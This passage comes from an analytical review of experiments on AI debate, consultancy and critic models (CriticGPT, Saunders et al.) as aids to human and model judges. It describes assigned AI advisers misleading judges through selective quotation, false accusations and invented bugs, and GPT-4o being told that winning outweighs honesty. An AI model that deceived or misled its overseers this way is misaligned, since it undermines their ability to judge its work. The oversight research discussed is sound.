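The percentages from Michael and colleagues are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each set-up, so one verdict changes a percentage by about four points. The percentages from Khan and colleagues are based on roughly 100 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 60 in debate.

The main problem in consultancy was that evidence never reached the judge, whereas in debate it was that the honest debater failed to use the evidence available. Khan and colleagues found that the story often contained a line that would have proved the right answer or disproved a false claim, but the honest debater didn't quote it. A more able debater would find more of those lines, but the opponent would presumably become more able too, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

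Some errors in debate would be easy to prevent. A judge who stops after one round has read two opening statements and no rebuttals, which defeats the purpose of having an opponent. In another 8% of the wrong verdicts in human debate, the judge changed sides and ended the debate before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in their experiment, so neither error could occur.

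The low figure for rhetoric and style is less reliable than the others. A missing quotation is easy to spot in a transcript, but a judge who trusted an adviser because of a confident tone may not have known that was the reason, let alone written it down.

Some judges also believed false accusations. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This gave debaters a reason to accuse their opponents of lying. In some debates, the dishonest debater won by convincing the judge that the honest one had lied. The researchers don't report how often this happened. These accusations are the closest thing in these experiments to a persuasive but wrong critique of an opponent's work, and they show that punishing lies, though sensible, can make a false critique more persuasive.

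### Selective quotation

A consultant assigned the wrong answer can usually argue for it without inventing anything, by accurately quoting the passages that fit it and leaving out those that would contradict it. Every quotation passes the software's check. The judge sees evidence that is genuine and consistent, but cannot know what the text between the excerpts contains.

Quoting more of the text does not prevent judges from being misled. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and human debaters 3.5%. Judges in the consultancies therefore read more of the original text, but still gave more wrong verdicts than judges in the debates.

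Michael and colleagues published two sessions on a single question that illustrate the mechanism. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian agent named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and repeatedly quoted a strong line from the sale, when Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest adviser would cite in favour of the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans are later arrested with the weapons, but said it would be a tough sell. The judge then asked for the opening and the ending of the story, but these did not settle the question. After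 eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but remarked that evidence might be hidden.

Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans' table during the sale and later leaves it in a stolen car, so that the theft of the car and the ammunition both point to them. The consultant had even quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but without the later passage, it reads like an incidental detail.

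In the debate on the same question, the judge also leaned towards the wrong answer at first, by 70% to 30%. The debater for the right answer had quoted the Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them, and the judge asked how. The debater replied with the passage in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car and another in which an officer reports finding it there. The judge noticed that the opponent had contested none of this and, after three turns from each debater, ended 99% sure of the right answer.

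The line about disturbances near the United States was genuine in both the debate and the consultancy, and the rebuttal did not show it to be false. The missing passage showed that Pashkov said it to win the Cubans' trust, not to state his motive.

In an AI debate on the same question, the GPT-4 debater assigned the wrong answer quoted the report about the invoice and tried to explain it as further trouble for the Americans. A skilled human adviser with that assignment had not mentioned the report. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because the contrast was clear, so the transcripts illustrate how selective quotation works but can't be used to estimate how often an opponent defeats it.

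A persistent judge can sometimes recover the missing passage without an opponent. In another published consultancy, on a story about people who undergo physical changes to live on other planets, the consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. One of the consultant's quotations broke off after mentioning the advantages of the changed bodies, and the judge kept asking for the text between the quotations. About twenty words after the break, the story describes a law that let convicts earn their freedom by serving one year in such a body for every five years of their sentence. This supported the correct answer, that the main benefit was efficient labour and shorter sentences. The judge needed many rounds and had to guess where to look, and Michael and colleagues call such a success atypical.

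Direct questions work less well, because honest and dishonest consultants can give the same reply. Suppose a judge who is 50% sure of the consultant's answer asks whether anything in the story supports the other one. An honest consultant may truthfully say that nothing does, but a dishonest one can say the same, and participants recommended this tactic to one another in their feedback sessions. If both kinds of consultant are equally likely to give that reply, the judge should still be 50% sure after hearing it.

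The judge can't assume the worst about whatever the consultant leaves out, as the sceptical buyer does in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, because the judge doesn't know what the story contains. Quotation limits also force even an honest consultant to leave out more than nine-tenths of the story, so a judge who held every omission against consultants would have to reject them all.

### The effect of hiding the text

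Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included double consultancy, so they can't tell how much of debate's ten-point advantage comes from the debaters' replies to each other and how much from the judge hearing a case for the right answer. An adviser arguing independently for the scapegoat answer might well have quoted the planted invoice without seeing the opponent's argument. A later study that trained debaters on the same stories did include double consultancy.

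Hiding the text also makes almost any advice look useful. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues began near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and were right 60% of the time even when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. These experiments therefore can't measure how much advice might lower the accuracy of a judge who has read the text or knows the subject.

These experiments also don't test judges who start out with a strong opinion. Michael and colleagues say their results may not carry over to situations such as those involving confirmation bias or politically charged questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that earlier readers had rated as unambiguous, yet in 26% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. The same difficulty would often arise in a dispute over whether a whole report gives a misleading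 impression.

Finally, the verified quotations favour the honest side. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge. When advisers could argue but not quote, the judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When advisers could quote but not argue, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could make up an alternative story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not find out. The same risk arises when a critic says that a published report omits an important fact, because the evidence is usually in another document and no software has verified it.

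## Experiments on factual claims with no hidden text

When a dispute concerns facts about the world, judges can compare an adviser's argument with what they already believe. Most people have an opinion about whether masks work, for example, though it may be wrong. Researchers can ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how many people an adviser talks out of a correct answer. This was hardly possible with the hidden stories, because a judge who has never read *The Cool War* has no opinion about why Pashkov sells the ammunition.

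In the experiments below, no software checks what an adviser says, so the judge can catch a falsehood only through prior knowledge or with the help of the adviser's opponent. The advisers argued from general knowledge except in an experiment on COVID-19, where they cited web pages that the judges couldn't open.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68, half of whom held mainstream scientific views and half of whom thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Someone whose general views are accurate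 can still misjudge such a claim, since a person who believes masks work may be reluctant to accept it.

The AI model GPT-4o played all the advisers. The researchers gave it both reliable and unreliable web sources, and told it that winning mattered more than complete honesty. In consultancy, the judge could question it over three rounds. It argued for the right answer in about half of the 448 sessions. The table shows how often judges were right afterwards, by their first answer and the side the consultant took.

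| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | All judges right afterwards | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49% | 40% | 61% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 19% | 9% | 28% |

The second row is the closest of the four to a persuasive but wrong critique. The judge has given a correct answer, the consultant says it is mistaken, and in half the sessions the judge abandons it. Consultants who disputed a wrong answer succeeded in three sessions out of four, so being right gave them a modest advantage. The two kinds of consultant argued in similar ways. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the arguments, conflicting evidence was the most common means of persuasion on both sides, and appeals to emotion were rare.

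In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, but in only 14% of those where the consultant agreed. These figures don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that disagreement frequently makes judges resist.

Across both rows with a wrong consultant, the deception rate was 63%. That is well above the 40% that Michael and colleagues measured with hidden stories, but here 39% of the answers were already wrong before the consultant began. Wrong consultants lowered accuracy from 61% to 37%, and right ones raised it from 62% to 84%. These changes are almost the same size, so a consultant like this one helps if it is right more than about 52% of the time.

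The sceptical judges kept their correct answers more often than the mainstream ones did, but the evidence for a real difference is too weak to credit the sceptics' distrust of authority. A statistical model that allowed for each judge taking part in several sessions found no significant difference between the two groups' overall accuracy in consultancy (p = 0.11).

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI persuaders with people who earned money by persuading. They ran an online quiz of ten two-choice questions that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, who was another participant for half of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the other half. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer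 the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Persuader's aim | Quiz takers who chose Claude's answer | Quiz takers who chose the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

Quiz takers with Claude were more accurate than those who worked alone when it argued for the right answer, and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Because each question had only two answers, the bottom row is also the deception rate. Claude outperformed the human persuaders by about three points when arguing for the right answer and ten when arguing for the wrong one. A quiz taker would therefore do better with Claude than with a human persuader only if it argued for the right answer at least three-quarters of the time. The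 human persuaders had a financial motive but no special training, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would compare with a skilled advocate.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to quiz takers discovering that Claude was unreliable. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to notice. A critic that is wrong in one objection out of ten would give them far fewer. When the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 in a second study, they found that persuasiveness depends on the model, so Claude's figures may not hold for other systems.

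### What an opponent adds

Adding an opponent made judges more accurate in the COVID-19 experiment. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15 points higher in debate than in consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was about five points and not statistically significant, although their accuracy in debate rose just as much, from 62% to 69%.

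However, the debates came second, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, since their initial accuracy was only two points higher. But they had practice, and people who reason carefully may be harder to mislead, so some of debate's ten-point lead could come from the judges rather than the set-up.

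Most of debate's lead over consultancy came from judges keeping correct answers. Among judges whose first answer was right but who had little confidence in it, 41% abandoned it in consultancy, compared with 12% in debate. Among those who were right and had strong initial confidence, the figures were 27% and 13%. Judges whose first answer was wrong corrected it about as often in debate as in consultancy, with no significant difference at any level of initial confidence.

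*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with a larger group of 507 people, who each judged one claim. The claims concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers and had no source text to draw on. Each participant chose between two statements before the session and again after it.

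In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The debater for the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This would be a good argument if no supersonic airliner had existed, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde has no reason to object. The opposing debater described Concorde's commercial service in the opening turn, which a consultant assigned the false statement would have no reason to do.

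The paper's main result is that debate improves judges' accuracy and consultancy doesn't. In the main debate group, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In the consultancy group, the number fell from 41 of 80 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%). Only the first change is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that debate beats consultancy, which would require comparing the two groups with each other.

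A rough comparison based on the published counts shows that the debate group was 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group after the sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24 points. The difference between the groups' changes in accuracy was larger, at 18.8 points in favor of debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy therefore depends on how low the debate group's accuracy was at the start.

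The starting score of 41.3% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, and part of that shortfall may have been bad luck. A group that scores low by chance will usually score closer to the average when asked again (regression to the mean), so some of the 16-point improvement might have occurred without any debate.

Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. With them included, which gives a better estimate, 157 of the 324 people who read a debate (48.5%) were right beforehand and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Regression to the mean can't explain much of this gain, since the combined group started near 50%, and 58 people corrected a wrong answer while only 25 abandoned a right one. So debate very probably helped people. Its 10-point lead over consultancy is still uncertain, with an interval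 from about −2 to +22, because the consultancy group had only 80 people.

The same counts show where the two set-ups differed most.

| First answer | Changed it after consultancy | Changed it after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 18 of 41 (44%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Wrong | 16 of 39 (41%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

A single consultant changed many minds in both directions, and the effects cancelled out because the consultant was right half the time. Debate corrected wrong answers at a similar rate but led far fewer people to abandon a right one. This breakdown is exploratory, but it matches the pattern in the COVID-19 results, which involved different claims, judges and advisers. An opponent seems to help mainly by protecting people from a false argument, and less by persuading them of a true one.

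Prior beliefs still mattered after a debate. The researchers had asked participants about each general topic, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the main debate group, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 62% to 70% among people with the correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong one. The second group gained more, partly because it had more room to improve, but was still wrong more often than right. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant by itself.

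Debate also had a different effect on judges' confidence. A common way to measure whether confidence is justified is the Brier score. If c is a judge's confidence in an answer, written as a fraction, and o is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = average of (c − o)²

A judge who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, so lower scores are better. A judge who is always 50% confident scores 0.25. In the COVID-19 experiment, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. After consultancy, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence in every answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* similarly reports that average confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy even though accuracy didn't improve. In the main debate group, confidence rose by 10 points and accuracy improved.

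### An adviser who is usually right

Advisers in all these experiments were wrong about half the time. Recchia and colleagues used a model that was right on three-quarters of the questions, and told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer and then chatted freely with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer. This resembles double consultancy, except that participants could then question the model and find out which answer it preferred.

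People who had read both arguments were less inclined to follow the model. Someone who began at 50% would typically end up giving the model's answer a probability of about 74% after reading the arguments, and about 83% without them. Those who had read the arguments were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but these were only a quarter of the total. Overall, the group with the arguments was right 73% of the time and the group without them 69%, both below the model's own 75%, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups.

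Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself or worked out the answer by combining things it had told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistent in its errors or deceives competently. The model they tested, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, so looking for contradictions has probably already become less useful.

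People who read both arguments also had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329 for the other group. Researchers compute the score in slightly different ways, so only the difference between the two groups matters here. Those who read both had less justified confidence even though they were better at resisting wrong answers, probably because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

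In an invented example, one judge always gives the adviser's answer a probability of 85% and another always gives it 55%. If the adviser is right three times in four, the trusting judge has a Brier score of 0.20 and the cautious one 0.23. If the adviser is right only half the time, the scores are 0.37 and 0.25. The trusting judge now has the worse score, although neither judge has changed. A good Brier score with a reliable adviser therefore doesn't prove that a judge would notice when the adviser is wrong.

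The second study gave people much more time and let them check facts. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants read a long answer by GPT-4, which was again right three times in four, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one case, GPT-4 had translated an English sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, and it mainly suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs on which the choice depended.

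These suggestions didn't help. The group that received them was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the model's wrong answers thought at least one in each list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But often fewer than half the suggestions in a list were, so a participant who worked through it could spend much of the 20 minutes on points that didn't matter.

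Participants in both groups became more confident in the system's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. The odds they gave to the correct answer roughly doubled on average, but simply becoming surer of whatever the system had said would produce the same improvement, because the system was usually right. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread.

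This finding counts against the idea that a reader who checks a false critique will see through it. It applies most directly to specialised questions that a layperson can't settle with a quick search, since the researchers had reworded the questions to prevent that. Readers can check a critique that misquotes a text in front of them much more easily than a claim about contract law.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone, and participants credited their careful questioning. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who took more than one turn with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the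 model. This strategy would produce better results than either alone without anyone detecting any errors by reasoning, and it would stop working once models know everything their users know.

The reanalysis is not conclusive, because people may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. It also doesn't explain why Bowman and colleagues' participants beat the model on the QuALITY stories. Those participants may have contributed reading skills that the model lacked.

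### Combining verdicts and setting some aside

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested whether a jury of people does better than a single judge by sorting 216 people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met, so the group's verdict was a count of their separate votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by the voter's confidence raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

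This was the highest accuracy of any set-up with human judges, but the benefit of voting was modest. Individual readers of a debate were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent jurors with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly the rate the researchers found. Weighting the votes by confidence made two more of the 72 groups correct, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points under both kinds of voting, mostly because people changed their minds after reading the debate, and voting then magnified that change.

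Discussion, like consultancy, made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the group of 127, people who had read the same debate discussed it in small online rooms for three to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose by five points, but their accuracy did not improve further, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

After a debate, however, more confident verdicts were more often right. People who judged debates alone or in discussion groups were right in 61% of their verdicts. This rose to 74% for verdicts they were at least 75% sure of, and to 75% for those they were at least 85% sure of. An organisation could therefore act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with more expertise. But only 28% of verdicts met the 85% threshold, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Such a filter also looks unsafe for a judge who has heard only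 one side, because consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy.

### AI models as judges

Developers would like to use AI models as judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive. The evidence that debate helps judges on factual claims is much weaker for AI models than for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, five proprietary models judged the same claims as the human participants, first without advice and then after a debate. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was just short of significance, and fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Three small open models also did worse after debates, including Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72% to 48%.

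These models initially knew far more about the claims than people did. To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect view of the general topic. After a debate, GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe, becoming a little more accurate when given a correct view and a little less accurate when given an incorrect one. This result is hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that keeps its assigned view may just be following the first instruction.

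Panels of models brought little benefit. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly better than three, as one would expect if copies of one model share the same biases, and requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help seven-member panels made up of different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the panel members also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the backgrounds.

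Rahman and colleagues are more optimistic about model judges. In their experiment, every kind of model judge did better in debate than in consultancy, and GPT-4o judges with the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants reached 78.5% in debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compare debate with different things. A judge can do better in debate than in consultancy and still do no better than with no advice. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest judge in the COVID-19 experiment, did 19 points better in debate than in consultancy, but only sometimes did better than when it answered alone.

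The researchers also tried GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B on 184 claims about climate change, without human judges. As with the COVID-19 claims, consultants arguing for the correct answer raised accuracy and those arguing for the wrong one lowered it sharply, while debate had smaller effects in both directions. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. About four-fifths of the climate claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored about 80%.

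*Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to revise an existing belief. This would explain why model judges gained much more from debates about hidden stories, where they could not have known the answer, than from debates about facts that were probably in their training data.

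## Experiments in which a critic helps the judge review a piece of work

A person who reviews a summary, a program or a funding application can usually check a critic's objection against the work itself, so a false critique should be easier to catch than in experiments where the judge can't see the story.

In the usual experiment, two groups of reviewers examine the same work. One group works alone, and the other also sees a list of faults written by an AI critic. The researchers plant a fault in the work or choose work with a known fault, so that they can tell whether a reviewer has found a real one. This makes it easy to count the faults that reviewers find, but every text in the test is flawed, so nobody can wrongly reject a sound one. In the notation of the break-even point, the test estimates aR, the judge's accuracy when the critic is right, but not aW.

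Work known to be sound is harder to obtain than work known to be flawed. An experimenter can plant a bug in a program, but a program in which nobody has found a bug may still contain one. If a reviewer rejects such a program after reading a critique, the critique may have misled the reviewer or may have exposed a real bug that everyone else missed. To find out which, an expert has to examine the program without seeing the critique, which is slow and expensive.

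A test on flawed texts alone can make a critic look much better than it would in use. Suppose that a share q of all texts are flawed, and that a critic raises a serious objection to a share h of the flawed texts and a share f of the sound ones. The proportion of its objections that concern a flawed text is

q·h / (q·h + (1 − q)·f)

If h is 0.9 and f is 0.2 (invented values), this proportion is 100% when every text is flawed, 82% when half are, and 33% when one in ten is, even though the critic behaves the same way in all three cases.

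### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reviewer can confirm this in seconds, because the story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve".

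In the main experiment, paid reviewers wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques by the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their honest best, and by the same people deliberately including a flaw that was hard to detect.

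Reviewers with assistance found about 50% more critiques. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor faults, and most were complaints that the summary left something out. On the model's own summaries, the share in which reviewers found anything to criticise rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

A lower rating could mean that the model's critiques pointed out real faults or that they persuaded reviewers to mark down good summaries. Saunders and colleagues admit that they can't tell which from their main results, because they had no way to distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

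The person who wrote each misleading summary planted a flaw in it and wrote down a critique of that flaw. The same person then checked whether the reviewers had found the flaw and judged whether each of their critiques was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
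| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The 18-point rise in the first row has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with eight suggestions, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that reviewers weren't adopting whatever the model offered. But assisted reviewers put forward more critiques overall, so they also put forward more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without assistance and about 0.39 with it, an increase of roughly 70%. If one serious objection is enough to reject a text, the risk to a sound text depends on the number of false objections reviewers accept, rather than their share of the list.

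This check also used only summaries with a planted flaw, so it can't show whether the model's own summaries deserved their lower ratings. The honest writers could have judged critiques of their own summaries for comparison, but they would have had a reason to dismiss those critiques. The writers of misleading summaries had no such reason, and may even have been generous to objections they hadn't thought of.

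In Saunders and colleagues' framework, a good critic should be able to explain the flaws it detects and unable to write a convincing critique of a sound answer. They also trained the model to estimate whether an answer contained any flaw, and a developer could use this estimate to withhold critiques of answers that look sound. They found no clear sign that the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it was narrower in larger models. Their models date from 2022, so this finding may no longer hold.

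### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, another team at OpenAI applied the same idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of ChatGPT's answers. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get round the check by giving another directory a similar name. A programmer can confirm this by imagining a directory called "/safedir2", which would pass the check.

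The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs. In the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, and tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. The second contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, but less like the mistakes that models normally make. The natural bugs were easier to find, since a contractor had already caught each of them.

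CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial objections far more often than people did.

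These results are connected. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique is more likely to include the real bug if it makes more claims, and that models which invent more bugs also catch more real ones. To control the balance, they generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

R + λn

where R is a second model's prediction of how highly a person would rate the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a number set by the researchers. Raising λ produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false accusations.

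No setting is best for every purpose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of identifying the real bug and a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments identifies the bug 51% of the time and contains at least one false comment 36% of the time. With five comments, the figures are 83% and 67%. If the program has no bug, extra comments only add to the risk that the judge wrongly rejects it.

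McAleese and colleagues say they don't know what balance between finding real bugs and inventing false ones would most improve the verdicts of people who rate AI output. Their tests could not have settled this, because every program in both sets had a known bug. A reviewer who rejected one of these programs because of an invented bug would have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The researchers recorded invented bugs as a defect of the critique, but this doesn't show how often such bugs lead people to reject good code.

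The count of invented bugs also depends on human judgment. Raters had to decide whether each critique contained a false or trivial claim, and the researchers note that people may struggle to check obscure ones. An invented bug that convinced the rater would not have been counted. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug to refer to than when they assessed critiques of unmodified code, which suggests that people find it hard to assess a critique when they don't already know what is wrong with the work.

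The most encouraging result came when contractors revised critiques drafted by CriticGPT. They could delete, edit or add comments, and they often deleted them but seldom added any. On the natural bugs, their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT's own. The researchers could not get CriticGPT alone to match these results by adjusting λ.

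So reviewers who have the code catch some false objections, but not all, because the joint critiques still contained more invented or trivial bugs than those that people wrote unaided. McAleese and colleagues measured invented and trivial bugs together, so it is unclear how many of the remaining objections were false. An accurate but trivial objection can mislead a reviewer about how serious a fault is, but it is easier to correct than a false one, since an author can concede the point and argue that it doesn't matter.

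### Marking down answers that looked flawless

The same paper includes a test on work that may have been sound. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

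The paper presents this as confirmation that CriticGPT can find hundreds of errors that people had missed. It may well have done so, but the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate sample without that filter.

Selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose a fresh reviewer would mark down 6% of all "flawless" answers, and the critic flags a quarter of the answers, including all of that 6%. A reviewer who saw only the flagged answers would then mark down 24% of them (0.06 / 0.25) without reading the critiques. The critic would be good at choosing which answers to recheck, but its arguments would not have changed any reviewer's judgment.

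Even if the critiques did change minds, the comparison doesn't show whether the changes were justified. A contractor who lowered a rating after reading about a subtle error may have learned of a real error or believed an invented one, and the answer counts towards the 24% either way. A better test would use only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, which would remove the effect of selection. Experts who had not seen the critiques could then decide which of the lowered ratings were justified. McAleese and colleagues don't report doing either.

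In 76% of the flagged cases, contractors read the critique and didn't mark the answer down substantially. Even if all the other verdicts were mistakes, the critic misled contractors about no more than a quarter of the answers it flagged. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o talked judges out of about half of their correct answers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

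An experiment on funding applications isolates the effect of a critique's text more cleanly. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries in a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go forward to the judges. They worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and written reasons for it.

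When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal, its reasons amounted to a critique. One condition showed the recommendation without the reasons, so any difference between it and the condition with reasons comes from the critique rather than from learning GPT-4's verdict.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of criteria in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper on the experiment. The organisers regarded some criteria as objective, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype, and others as subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table gives the percentage of proposals that evaluators passed. The figures in the last two columns for each type of recommendation follow from the paper's estimates of how much the AI system's advice changed the pass rate.

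| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

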